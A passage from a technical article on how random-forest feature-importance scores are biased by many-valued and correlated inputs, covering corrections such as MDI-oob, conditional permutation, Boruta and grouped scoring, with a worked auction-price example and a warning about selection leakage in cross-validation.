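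Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, propose a similar correction that combines training and out-of-bag cases. Loecher shows that both methods amount to adding a penalty to a group's impurity when its training and out-of-bag outcomes disagree. Such penalties almost eliminated the shuffled energy column's score. The scores of the real energy columns also changed with the strength of the penalty, so the choice of correction can affect the ranking of genuine inputs.

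Out-of-bag scoring takes little extra time. In one test by Li and colleagues, MDI-oob took about 3.8 seconds in plain Python, while scikit-learn's faster compiled code took 1.4 seconds to train the forest. Some of the corrected scores are negative, which makes them harder to explain, and the scores still vary more for inputs with many categories. The out-of-bag cases also come from the same table as the training cases, so a chance association in that table can appear in both.

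Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer another correction, which is almost as fast to compute as the ordinary score and is available in the R package ranger. It compares each input's score with the score from random splits on the same input, an idea related to the shadow inputs that some selection methods use. A genomics study, *Determinants of mutation susceptibility along the genome are largely invariant*, notes that the forest cannot be used for prediction because of the random splits, so the analyst has to train a second one.

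SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, have the same bias if the calculation includes training cases. Loecher found that they assigned importance to Titanic passengers' ID numbers, which have nothing to do with survival. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), the bias also affects tree-based models other than random forests. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) replaces each SHAP value with a range and ranks inputs by a pessimistic value. This lowers the scores of useless inputs with many values, but the paper does not claim to remove the bias completely.

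### Choosing the input before the cut point

Strobl and colleagues recommend conditional inference forests, which choose the input for each split before searching for a cut point. The software tests each input's association with the outcome, picks the input with the smallest p-value, and then searches for a cut point on that input alone. If no input passes the test, the tree stops growing there. The test accounts for the number of categories, so an input gains no advantage from having more of them. The forest must also draw its samples without replacement to remove the bias from repeated cases.

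This testing takes time. On the RNA data, Strobl and colleagues needed 4.82 seconds for a corrected forest sampled without replacement and 0.18 seconds for a standard one. With 1,000 cases, 50 inputs and 100 trees, Li and Melikechi needed about 363 seconds for the corrected forest and 1.2 seconds for the standard one. Zhou and Hooker's correction took 7 seconds on the same task.

Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, made the method faster by ending tests early and trying fewer cut points, with little effect on the quality of the rankings. They then trained three simple types of model on the top-ranked inputs from 22 classification data sets. Among 17 ranking methods, their version had an average rank of 6.08 and the standard forest 6.27. They also chose each method's settings on these data sets, so such a small difference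 is weak evidence that the corrected forest is better. The correction reduces the advantage of many-valued inputs but doesn't remove it, because the ranking still adds up falls in impurity on training cases.

The corrected forest also tends to split on useless inputs when useful ones are rare. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, two of them useful, only 9% of its splits used a useful input. The figure rose to 100% when Milletich and colleagues made all the inputs available at each split, but this requires many more tests.

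### Shallower trees and added noise

Setting a larger minimum leaf size takes no extra computation. In scikit-learn's Titanic example, raising it from 1 to 20 lowered accuracy on training passengers from 100% to 81.0% but raised accuracy on test passengers from 81.4% to 83.2%. However, large leaves can hide effects in small groups. Li and colleagues suggest growing deep trees and calculating importance only from the splits near the top, which leaves the forest's predictions unchanged. They expect the bias to be very small when the groups in those splits contain more than about √n cases, or about 32 when n is 1,000.

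They also compared several remedies on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 50 inputs, each with between 2 and 51 distinct values. Five of the ten inputs with the fewest values affected the outcome, a deliberately hard test for impurity importance. For a two-class outcome, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen useful input scored higher than a randomly chosen useless one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

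| Score | Minimum leaf size 1 | Minimum leaf size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Zhou and Hooker's correction | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Corrected impurity in ranger | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With fully grown trees, ordinary impurity importance usually ranked useless inputs above useful ones. Larger leaves improved its rankings a great deal but hardly changed those of MDI-oob, the out-of-bag version. Permutation importance did no better than chance because the useful inputs had weak effects and the forest predicted poorly, so shuffling any column made little difference. It improved when the researchers made the effects stronger.

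Li and Melikechi propose the even simpler remedy of adding a tiny random number to every value of each categorical input. If the categories are coded 0, 1 and 2, adding a number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 makes every value distinct without mixing the categories. All the inputs then have the same number of cut points, and any forest software can use the altered table. Inputs still get credit for fitting noise, but X and Z in the earlier example now share it equally, each with half of the importance.

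One test used 425 inputs to predict whether 306 patients with bladder cancer would survive for 18 months. The inputs were 423 measurements of small RNA molecules, the patient's age, and the stage of the cancer, which had three categories. Doctors already know that stage predicts survival. Over 50 seeds, the standard forest gave stage a median rank of 36, so a screen that kept the top 20 inputs would usually have discarded it. With added noise, its median rank was 1. Zhou and Hooker's correction gave 2.5, and a conditional inference forest gave 40.5.

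Adding noise increased the total time from 1.2 to 1.9 seconds in the test with 1,000 cases. It had no consistent effect on accuracy across 33 other data sets. But in data on thyroid disease, a selection procedure that used the altered forest dropped two inputs with clinical value.

### When the bias is harmless

The bias does not distort the ranking when all the inputs are of the same type and have the same number of values. Strobl and colleagues give gene-expression studies as an example, because every input in them is a continuous measurement. Useless inputs still receive some importance, but the scores do not favour any of them. Li and Melikechi prove that if all the inputs are continuous, useless and statistically interchangeable, each has the same expected share of the total importance.

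Impurity importance can be biased even between inputs with the same number of categories. Nembrini and colleagues report that it favours genetic variants whose rarer form appears more often in the data. Two variants may both have three possible values, but if nearly everyone has the same value for one of them, splits on that variant can separate only a few people from the rest.

With mixed inputs, the bias grows with the share of the outcome that is noise. In the example with X and Z, all the importance that comes from fitting noise goes to X, the numerical input. If the noise has a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, X receives about 52% of the importance and Z about 48%, close to the correct equal shares.

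## Correlated inputs: divided credit and unrealistic cases

Importance scores can also mislead when inputs are correlated, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together. Such inputs carry some of the same information about the outcome, and the credit for it can be divided among them, go almost entirely to one, or go partly to inputs with no effect of their own.

### Divided credit

Suppose an input would have an impurity importance of 0.008 on its own, and the analyst discards everything below 0.005. If the table contains two identical copies of this input, perhaps because someone merged two databases, each split that would have used the input uses one of the copies at random. Each copy therefore scores about 0.004, and the screen removes both, losing information that was worth keeping. With five copies, each would score about 0.0016.

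Louppe proves that with unlimited data and fully developed trees, the scores of all the inputs add up to the total information they carry about the outcome. A copy of an input adds no information, so any credit it receives lowers the combined score of the other inputs.

Permutation scores can shrink even more. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that in a linear regression the expected permutation importance of an input, measured in squared error, is

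2 · β² · Var(x)

where β is the input's weight in the regression and Var(x) is its variance. If the regression gives each of two identical copies half the weight, each copy gets only a quarter of the original score, because the formula squares the weight. The drop-and-retrain score of each copy is zero, as in the earlier example with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

| Score | Input alone | Each of two identical copies | Both copies as one group |
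|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity | 0.008 | about 0.004 | about 0.008 |
| Permutation (linear regression) | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Drop and retrain | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |

With any of these scores, a cut-off of 0.005 removes both copies if the analyst judges them one at a time.

### Masking

Near-duplicate inputs in real data are seldom identical, and a slightly better one can take nearly all the credit, an effect called masking. In an example from Louppe, input X1 determines the outcome perfectly and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of it. Suppose both have two equally common values and agree in 99% of cases. If each split considers one randomly chosen input, half of the trees start with X1 and half with X2, and their average Gini scores are about 0.26 and 0.24. If each split considers both inputs, every tree starts with X1, which leaves nothing for X2 to explain. X1 then scores 0.5 and X2 scores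 zero, even though X2 alone predicts the outcome almost as well.

The number of inputs tried per split therefore controls how strong masking can be. With p inputs and K of them tried at each split, the chance that the stronger input is absent when the weaker one is available is

(p − K) / (p − 1)

For 900 inputs, this is about 97% when K is 30, 67% when K is 300, and zero when K is 900. A small K protects the weaker input but leads to more splits on useless inputs.

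Adding useless inputs can raise a masked input's score. If the table in Louppe's example gains a column of noise and each split considers two of the three inputs, a third of the trees have only X2 and the noise available at the first split. These trees split on X2, so its average score rises from zero to about 0.16. Conversely, masking can grow stronger when an analyst removes weak inputs and ranks the rest again. If K is the square root of p, going from 900 inputs to 25 lowers the chance above from 97% to 83%.

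### Credit for another input's effect

Correlation can also raise importance scores. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of 12 inputs plus a little noise. The first four inputs correlated strongly with one another, and the others were independent. The last column of the table follows from the weights and correlations they chose.

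| Inputs | Weight in the outcome | Correlation with each other | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| X3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| X5, X6 | −5 | 0 | −0.36 |
| X7 | −2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| X8 to X12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X4 has no effect of its own, but it is positively correlated with three inputs that have effects. The first split evaluates each input separately, so X4 is a much better choice there than X5. When the forest tried several inputs per split, its trees started with X3 or X4 more often than with X5 or X6. Later splits removed most of this advantage, because the trees had often already split on X1 or X2. Permutation importance still greatly overstated the importance of the correlated inputs, especially when the forest tried few inputs per split.

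Permutation scores can be too high or too low, depending on the data. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* notes that they can be high for an input that adds little predictive information beyond the other inputs, and low when many combinations of inputs predict the outcome equally well.

### Cases that never occur

Shuffling one of two correlated inputs leaves much of their shared information in the other, so the rise in error understates what the two contribute together. Shuffling also creates combinations of values that never occur, and the model's predictions for them are little more than guesses. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

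Shuffling a correlated input can inflate its importance score by creating unrealistic cases. For example, an outcome might equal X1 plus a little noise, while X2 has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with X1. Both inputs run from 0 to 1. If both are 0.1 in one case and shuffling changes X2 to 0.9, the right prediction is still about 0.1, but no training case resembles the altered one. Some trees place it in a leaf with training cases where both inputs are low, while others place it with cases where both are high and predict something near 0.9. The error rises, so X2 looks important.

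Neural networks have a related problem. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data of this kind and found that their predictions differed much more for combinations of input values far from the training cases. These erratic predictions can also make an input look important.

In a larger test with 2,000 cases, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the inputs correctly, because a straight line continues in the same direction where there are no data. When Hooker and Mentch lowered the pair's weights to 0.8, forests and networks still ranked the pair too high under strong correlation, even with 5,000 cases.

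They also ranked 14 inputs for predicting hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature had a high out-of-bag permutation score but a low score when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. A screen based on the first score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed the later analysis. The low score after retraining may also understate temperature's importance, because the public data set records how warm the air feels, and a new forest can use that column instead.

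Retraining avoids unrealistic cases because the new model learns to ignore the shuffled column, but it is slow. A faster first step may be to check whether unrealistic cases have distorted the scores, and *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for this.

### Shuffling among similar cases

Strobl and colleagues propose conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among cases that are similar in the inputs it correlates with. For each tree, the procedure is as follows:

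1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Select the other inputs to hold roughly constant. In the simulation, these were the ones with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the input under study.
3. Collect every cut point that the tree uses on those inputs, and divide all the cases into a grid at these points.
4. Shuffle the input under study only within each cell of the grid, and measure the accuracy again.

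The importance is the average fall in accuracy over all the trees. If a tree splits on sex, for example, the procedure shuffles pregnancy among women and among men separately, so it creates no pregnant men.

In the simulation with 12 inputs, this brought the scores of X1 and X2 close to those of X5 and X6, which have weights of the same size. The scores of X3 and X4 fell but remained somewhat too high. The trees still split on correlated inputs more often and nearer the top, and a coarse grid leaves some of the correlation in place.

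Strobl and colleagues also ranked 104 chemical properties of 310 short protein fragments by how well each predicted binding. One property, pol3, correlated only with unimportant inputs and rose from 11th place to 7th under conditional permutation. Another, h2y8, correlated with an important input and fell from 8th to 9th. A screen that kept the top eight would include h2y8 but not pol3 under ordinary permutation, and the reverse under conditional permutation.

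The method also extends to other models, including neural networks. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines it as replacing an input's value with a random draw from the values plausible given all the other inputs. One way to approximate the draw is to predict the input from the others and add the prediction error from another, randomly chosen case. This works if the errors don't depend on the other inputs, which is a strong assumption for most real data.

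### Whether a redundant input should score high

Conditional permutation gives a low score to any input that the others can replace. In a linear regression with two inputs whose correlation is ρ, and which relate to each other linearly, the formula from Hooker and Mentch becomes

2 · β² · Var(x) · (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the score by 81%, and two identical copies both score zero.

Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Strobl and colleagues argue that most applications need the conditional score, and illustrate this with hospital deaths. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths because they tend to treat sicker patients, but the link disappears among equally ill patients. Once a model includes how ill the patients are, the complication rate adds little or nothing to its predictions.

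*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that a high score for a correlated input can still be useful. In genetics, a variant that affects a disease often correlates with its neighbours, so high scores for the neighbours can help researchers find the right region. The same study found that ordinary permutation scores were unbiased when no input affected the outcome, but dividing them by their standard error introduced a bias. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* calls high scores for redundant inputs "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance.

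The right score depends on the question. The ordinary score is better for a biologist who wants to find every gene related to a disease. The conditional score is better for an engineer deciding whether to remove one sensor while keeping the others, and retraining the model without that sensor is better still. But low scores from either method do not justify removing several inputs at once.

### Noise ranked above real effects

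Correlation can also distort impurity scores enough to rank useless inputs above useful ones. Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, simulated 250 cases with 100 inputs. The first 50 inputs correlated with one another, and six of them affected the outcome. The other 50 were independent noise. When the six inputs explained only 10% of the variation in the outcome and the correlation was strong, impurity importance ranked the noise above them on average. When they explained 40%, they ranked only slightly above the noise.

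This happens because correlated inputs give similar splits, so the trees use each of them less often, while an independent noise input has no close substitute. As the correlation rose, the trees made a larger share of their splits on the noise, and each of these splits added to its importance. Permutation importance and MDI-oob, which use out-of-bag cases, still ranked the six real inputs first.

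Agarwal and colleagues propose a score called MDI+. They show that a tree's predictions are the same as those of a linear regression in which each column records which side of one split a case falls on. An input's impurity importance, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the share of variation in the training outcomes that splits on that input explain. MDI+ improves on this by adding the original input as another column, shrinking the regression weights to limit overfitting, and predicting each case with weights estimated without that case.

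MDI+ also gave more stable rankings on real data. Agarwal and colleagues ranked 5,000 genes by how well they predicted the response of cancer cells to 24 drugs, and repeated this for 32 random divisions of the data. For 22 of the drugs, fewer different genes appeared in the top ten across these divisions with MDI+ than with any other score they tried. Stability alone does not show that these are the right genes, but MDI+ also gave high ranks to nearly all the genes that earlier research had linked to the drugs.

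Another simulation suggests that the pattern of correlation matters as well as its strength. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) averaged impurity scores over 1,000 runs. Real inputs scored highest when all the inputs were independent or equally correlated, but noise inputs scored highest when some correlations were stronger than others.

*Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives*, the 2025 study of road accidents, says that forests can handle correlated inputs "without significantly distorting their importance measures". These results show that the claim does not hold in general, since even a single duplicate column can halve an impurity score. Correlated inputs often do little harm to a forest's predictions, however.

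The study ranked its inputs by impurity importance, compared shortlists of different lengths on validation data, and kept the top 100. This comparison supports using the shortlist for prediction, but it does not show that the discarded inputs were unrelated to injuries or that the order of the 100 is meaningful. The researchers also converted categories such as weather and light conditions into numerical or yes-or-no columns. If one input becomes several yes-or-no columns, those columns must correlate, because a "yes" in one means a "no" in all the others, and they divide the credit for the original input.

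### Scoring inputs in groups

The practical remedy is to find groups of correlated inputs before applying a cut-off:

1. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of numerical inputs in the training data. This is the ordinary correlation after replacing each value with its rank, so it detects any steadily rising or falling relationship, even a curved one.
2. Use one minus the absolute correlation as the distance between two inputs, and let a clustering program merge the closest ones. A limit of 0.2, applied to the most distant pair in each group, ensures that all inputs in a group have correlations of at least 0.8 with one another, ignoring the sign.
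3. Score each group as a unit, either by shuffling all its columns together on held-out cases or by removing them all and retraining.
4. Apply the cut-off to the group's score.
5. Keep one or more inputs from each group that passes, choosing those that are cheap, reliable and seldom missing, and check that a model trained on them predicts about as well as one with the whole group.

When shuffling a group of columns, the analyst should move each case's values as a block, so that, for example, Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature still agree. Adding up the impurity scores within a group is faster but favours large groups. For example, twenty useless columns with scores of 0.0005 each would total 0.01 and pass a cut-off of 0.005.

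If the analyst retrains the forest, removing the group is better than shuffling it. In *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that removing or shuffling a single input made almost no difference to the new forest's accuracy. In one data set, however, shuffling three or more inputs gave clearly lower accuracy than removing them, because the forest sometimes had only shuffled columns to choose from at a split.

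Fixed groups can still leave some masking, because an input may also correlate with inputs outside its group. Zhou and colleagues ranked seven measurements of wheat kernels by how well they identified three varieties. They grouped inputs by their correlation among kernels of the same variety, so that two measurements would not seem related just because both differ between varieties. To score an input, they removed its whole group and measured how much accuracy improved when they put that input back. The groove length was grouped with the kernel length, but it also correlated with the area and perimeter, which were in another group. Those two inputs stayed in the model and continued to mask the groove length's importance.

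Zhou and colleagues got a much higher score for groove length when they made a separate list of correlated inputs for each measurement and removed everything on that list. This takes two forests per input, or 1,800 for a table with 900 columns. They checked the new scores against what is known about wheat, not against simulated data with a known answer, so there is limited evidence that the scores are more accurate.

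Correlations between pairs can also miss an input that several others determine together. In the wheat data, compactness is calculated from area and perimeter, and its ordinary permutation score was close to zero even though compactness alone helps to identify the variety. The analyst can look for such inputs by predicting each input from all the others and checking which are predicted almost perfectly.

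Finally, the analyst should record each group's score, the inputs kept and dropped, and the correlations among those inputs. Readers can then see which inputs are interchangeable and which dropped inputs could replace the kept ones if a sensor fails or a measurement becomes too expensive.

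## Choosing a cut-off and testing it on unseen data

Even a ranking free of these biases does not show where the useful inputs end and the noise begins. The analyst has to choose a cut-off and then test how well the shortened table works on cases that were not used to make that choice.

### Fixed scores and fixed numbers

The simplest rule keeps every input that scores above a fixed number, such as 0.005. Scikit-learn's impurity scores sum to 1, so this cut-off becomes stricter as the number of inputs grows. With 66 inputs the average score is 0.015 and an input can pass with a third of the average, while with 900 inputs the average is 0.0011 and an input needs more than four times the average. If a table contains only 20 similar columns of noise, each scores about 0.05, so all of them pass.

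Keeping a fixed number of inputs makes sense when a practical limit sets the number, for example when a machine has room for only ten sensors. Otherwise the number is a guess, and a rule that keeps ten inputs will do so whether three matter or three hundred. In tidymodels' workshop slides *Feature selection*, a filter kept three of 30 simulated inputs, 15 of which were noise. It removed all the noise inputs, but also 12 of the 15 real ones.

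The other common rules either compare each input with artificial noise or measure the error as inputs leave the table.

| Rule | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | Inputs above a chosen score | Its meaning changes with the number of inputs |
| Fixed number | The top k inputs | It keeps k inputs even if all are noise |
| Random probes | Inputs that outscore added random columns | A few probes let a lot of noise through |
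| Shadow inputs | Inputs that outscore shuffled copies of real columns | It keeps redundant inputs |
| Repeated elimination | The set with the lowest error as weak inputs leave | Many sizes often give almost the same error |

### Random probes

A random probe is a column of random values that the analyst adds to the table before training the forest. Its importance score shows what an input can get by chance, and the analyst keeps only the inputs that score higher.

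Suppose the table contains s probes of the same type as a certain useless input. Nothing distinguishes this input from the probes, so each of the s + 1 columns is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the useless input beats every probe is therefore

1 / (s + 1)

A single probe lets through half of the useless inputs on average, or 445 if 890 of 900 inputs are useless. Nineteen probes let through 5%, or about 45, and 99 probes let through 1%, or about nine. The number in any one run can be far from these averages, because all the inputs are compared with the same probes and one probe that scores high by chance excludes many of them at once.

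Extra probes also make it harder for weak but useful inputs to pass, and they take up places in the random subsets that the forest considers at each split. In the earlier example with ten useful inputs among 900, adding 900 probes raises the share of subsets with no useful input from about 71% to about 79%, again using a subset size equal to the square root of the number of columns.

### Why the probes should be shuffled copies

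The formula holds only if the probes resemble the inputs. Impurity scores favour inputs with many distinct values, so if an analyst adds random decimals to a table of yes-or-no answers, the probes may score higher than useful answers. If the probes are random yes-or-no values, a useless blood measurement can easily outscore them for the same reason.

A shadow input is a shuffled copy of a real column. It keeps every value, including rare categories and extreme numbers, but shuffling breaks its links with the outcome and the other columns. A random-number generator would need careful tuning to match a real column this closely.

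When the importance score is biased, each input should be compared with shuffled copies of itself. In Loecher's RNA data, using the shuffled energy column's score as the threshold for every input would have eliminated all but three. To give every input 19 shuffled copies, the analyst can train 19 forests, each with one fresh copy of every column, instead of adding all the copies to one very large table.

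Shuffling an input to create its shadows also breaks its links with the other inputs. As a result, an input that has no effect of its own but correlates with one that does usually ranks above its shadows. Keeping such inputs is correct if the aim is to find everything related to the outcome, but it makes it harder to get a short list.

### Boruta

The best-known procedure with shadow inputs is Boruta, an R package that Kursa and Rudnicki (2010), in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package*, named after a Slavic forest god. They credit the underlying idea to Stoppiglia and colleagues, who compared real inputs with random ones in 2003. Boruta aims to find all relevant inputs, and works as follows:

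1. Copy every input and shuffle each copy. If the table has fewer than five inputs, add copies until there are five.
2. Train a random forest on the real inputs and the shadows together.
3. Compute the permutation importance of every column, divided by its variation across trees.
4. Find the highest score among the shadows, and record a win for every real input that beats it.
5. Test whether each undecided input has won significantly more or less than half of the rounds so far.
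6. Confirm the inputs with significantly more wins, and permanently remove those with significantly fewer.
7. Delete the shadows, make new ones and repeat until every input has a verdict or the procedure reaches its limit on the number of forests.

These scaled scores depend on the number of trees, but this does no harm in Boruta because the shadows' scores come from the same forest.

Boruta needs many rounds because a useless input can beat the best shadow by chance in any single round. With 900 inputs of the same type and 900 shadows, a particular useless input has a 1 in 901 chance of beating every shadow in a round. But if 890 of the inputs are useless, the chance that at least one of them does so is 890 / (890 + 900), or about 50%.

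The test in step 5 treats an input that is exactly as strong as the best shadow as a fair coin, which wins each round with probability 1/2. For 20 rounds, the chance of 15 or more wins is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

where the six numbers count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins. The chance of five or fewer wins is the same. An input with 15 wins is thus probably stronger than the best shadow, one with five wins is probably weaker, and one with ten needs more rounds. A table with many inputs gives chance many opportunities, so the threshold should be stricter. To keep the risk of any false confirmation among 12 inputs below 1%, the analyst can divide 1% by 12, and an input then needs 18 wins in 20.

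Kursa and Rudnicki demonstrate Boruta on ozone data with 12 inputs. After 48 forests, it had confirmed nine inputs and rejected three: the day of the month, the day of the week and wind speed. Wind speed had still scored higher than every shadow in 12.5% of the forests, and visibility, which was confirmed, had failed to do so in 8%. When they stopped the procedure after 42 forests, both inputs were undecided. For such cases, the package offers a rough tie-break that compares an input's median score with that of the best shadow.

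A harder test used Madelon, an artificial data set with 2,000 cases and 500 inputs, of which 20 carry information and 480 are noise. Boruta confirmed 20 inputs and rejected 480. Kursa and Rudnicki then split the data ten times into 90% for selection and training and 10% for testing. On average, a forest with all 500 inputs misclassified 29% of the test cases, a forest with Boruta's selection misclassified 10%, and a forest with the same number of inputs from the top of an ordinary forest ranking misclassified 11%. The ordinary ranking was therefore about as good as Boruta's selection, but it could not have determined how many inputs to keep.

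Running more rounds of the coin-flip test, like repeating the analysis with different seeds, does not account for chance in which patients are in the table. If a useless input happens to match the outcome well among these patients, it has that advantage in every round.

### Repeated elimination

Recursive feature elimination uses prediction error to choose how many inputs to keep. The analyst trains a forest on all the inputs, ranks them, removes the lowest-scoring ones, and repeats this with the rest until few are left. The analyst measures the error on held-out cases for each set of inputs and keeps the set with the lowest error. Ranking again after each removal can help when inputs are correlated, since an input may rise once a near-duplicate is gone.

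The error often gives little guidance on exactly how many inputs to keep. *Recursive Feature Elimination*, a textbook chapter, explains that performance typically stays almost flat as useless inputs are removed and worsens once useful ones are removed too. In its example, which predicts Parkinson's disease with forests of 10,000 trees, the best size was 377 inputs. After highly correlated inputs were removed, about 30 inputs gave nearly the same performance as larger sets, although the filtered forests predicted slightly worse overall. When the curve is flat, chance partly determines which size has the lowest error, so it is reasonable to choose the smallest set whose error is within random variation of the lowest.

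In one version of the chapter's procedure, which ranked inputs by how well each predicted the disease on its own, the selected set of 128 inputs beat only 32 of 100 random sets of 128 inputs with low correlations. Comparing a selected set with random sets of the same size takes little effort and shows whether the ranking contributed anything beyond making the table smaller.

*Truncated Out-of-Bag Probability Gain* (Oh, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on 26 data sets. It used lists of 5 to 20 inputs and four types of later model, none of them a neural network. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Most of the results held up well on another 24 data sets.

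| Method | AUC, first 26 data sets | AUC, next 24 data sets | Seconds for one round on the first 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One impurity ranking | 0.862 | 0.793 | 23 |
| Repeated elimination | 0.860 | 0.796 | 37 |
| Boruta | 0.845 | 0.775 | 206 |
| VSURF | 0.866 | not run | 22,859 |

VSURF first drops inputs below a noise threshold and then adds the remaining ones step by step. It predicted slightly better than a single ranking but took about 1,000 times as long. Repeated elimination was no better than a single ranking on the first group of data sets and barely better on the second. Boruta did worst of the four, probably because the test cut its list to at most 20 inputs. Boruta tries to keep every relevant input, so near-duplicates can fill a list that short.

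### The auction-price example

fastai's *Tabular Modeling Deep Dive*, a public notebook and a chapter of a free machine-learning textbook, shows the whole process, from a forest ranking to a neural network. The task is to predict the auction prices of bulldozers and other heavy equipment. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual prices, so an error of 0.23 means a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.26.

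The notebook trains on 404,710 sales and tests on 7,988 validation sales from October to December 2011. The validation sales should be later than the training sales, because the task is to predict future prices. But the code puts a sale in the training set if it is from before 2011 or from January to September of any year, so the training set includes sales from January to April 2012. The errors on future sales may be higher than those in the table.

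| Step | Inputs | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Forest with all inputs | 66 | 0.2340 |
| Keep impurity scores above 0.005 | 21 | 0.2303 |
| Remove four near-duplicates | 17 | 0.2319 |
| Remove two identifiers | 15 | 0.2295 |
| Train the forest only on sales after 2004 | 15 | 0.2280 |
| Neural network, trained on all years | 14 | 0.2264 |
| Average of the last forest and the network | 15 and 14 | 0.2221 |

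The cut at 0.005 removed two-thirds of the inputs without raising the error. The notebook then clusters the remaining inputs by rank correlation, which shows close pairs such as the year of sale and the number of days since the first sale. It removes the suspected duplicates one at a time and retrains a small forest each time. This forest explained 87.7% of the variation in out-of-bag prices with all 21 inputs, and between 87.3% and 87.8% with one suspected duplicate removed. Removing four inputs together, one from each close pair, left 87.5%, so the notebook drops all four.

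Small differences in the table deserve little weight. When the notebook later retrains the forest with 17 inputs, the error is 0.2329 instead of 0.2319 because the random draws differ. The rise from 0.2303 to 0.2319 after removing near-duplicates is not much larger.

Two of the 17 remaining inputs, SalesID and MachineID, were numbers identifying each sale and each machine. To find out why they mattered, the notebook trains another forest to tell the validation sales from the training sales. The most important inputs were the number of days since the first sale, with a score of 0.89, SalesID with 0.09 and MachineID with 0.01. According to the notebook, the identifiers probably increase over time. A forest can then use them to recognise the period of a sale, and what it learns about old number ranges may not hold for later sales. The error fell from 0.2329 to 0.2303 without SalesID, to 0.2307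 without MachineID and to 0.2295 without either.

Drift over time is a plausible explanation but perhaps not a complete one. SalesID has as many distinct values as the table has rows, and impurity importance inflates the scores of such inputs even when they are useless. The same bias affects the scores from the forest that separated old sales from new ones. In the fast.ai forum thread *Why not drop SalesID from training dataset*, a student was surprised to find SalesID among the 15 most important inputs. Someone suggested in reply that sequential numbers can stand for something real, such as a date or a location. A shuffled copy of SalesID, added as a shadow input, could help settle the matter. If the copy also scored above 0.005, having that many distinct values would be enough on its own to get an input past the cut-off.

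Another user's re-run of the notebook, also titled *Tabular Modeling Deep Dive*, shows how easily the results can change. The same cut-off kept 22 inputs instead of 21. The user then removed the number of days since the first sale and the two identifiers, which raised the error from 0.231 to 0.275, although removing any one of the three alone had raised it by at most 0.005. Each could partly replace the others as a record of time, and the year of sale had already been removed as a near-duplicate. The neural network, trained on 14 of the 15 remaining inputs, had an error of 0.269, much higher than the original's 0.226.

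The network in the original notebook had two hidden layers of 500 and 250 units. It used the forest's shortlist minus one more input, a machine-model description with many categories, and predicted slightly better than the forest. The notebook does not train a network on all 66 inputs, so the shortlist's effect on the network's accuracy is unknown. It also uses the same validation sales to judge every step, which makes the final errors look too low. This effect is probably small with nearly 8,000 sales and only a handful of decisions, but it can be very large in a table with few cases and many inputs.

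### Repeating the screen inside each fold

Cross-validation splits the data into parts, called folds, and holds each one back in turn for testing. A common mistake is to screen the inputs on the whole table first and cross-validate only the later model. The outcomes in every test fold have then already helped to choose the inputs. This is a form of leakage, in which information that would not be available in real use makes results look too good.

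The effect is clearest with pure noise. Suppose a dataset has 50 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 columns of coin flips. By chance, about 13 columns will match the diagnosis, or its opposite, for at least 36 of the 50 patients. If the analyst keeps only these columns and predicts by majority vote, the prediction is right for about 96% of the patients. Cross-validating the vote hardly lowers this figure, because the analyst chose the columns using all 50 patients, including those in the test folds. For new patients, the vote is right half the time. If the analyst had chosen the columns using 40 patients and tested them on the other ten, the accuracy would have been about 50%.

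*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on 60 cases with random labels. When screening came before cross-validation, the model appeared to classify 93.3% of the cases correctly. When screening and tuning took place inside each fold, it classified 31 of the 60 correctly, or 51.7%.

Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that selecting genes on all the samples before cross-validation makes the estimated error far too low. According to Kursa and Rudnicki, the pair obtained a classifier that used only uninformative inputs, yet was 100% accurate on its training cases and gave random answers on test cases. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* credits Ambroise and McLachlan with identifying the most severe form of this bias. It also describes a milder form, in which the analyst ranks the inputs on training cases only but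 uses the test cases both to choose how many inputs to keep and to estimate the error.

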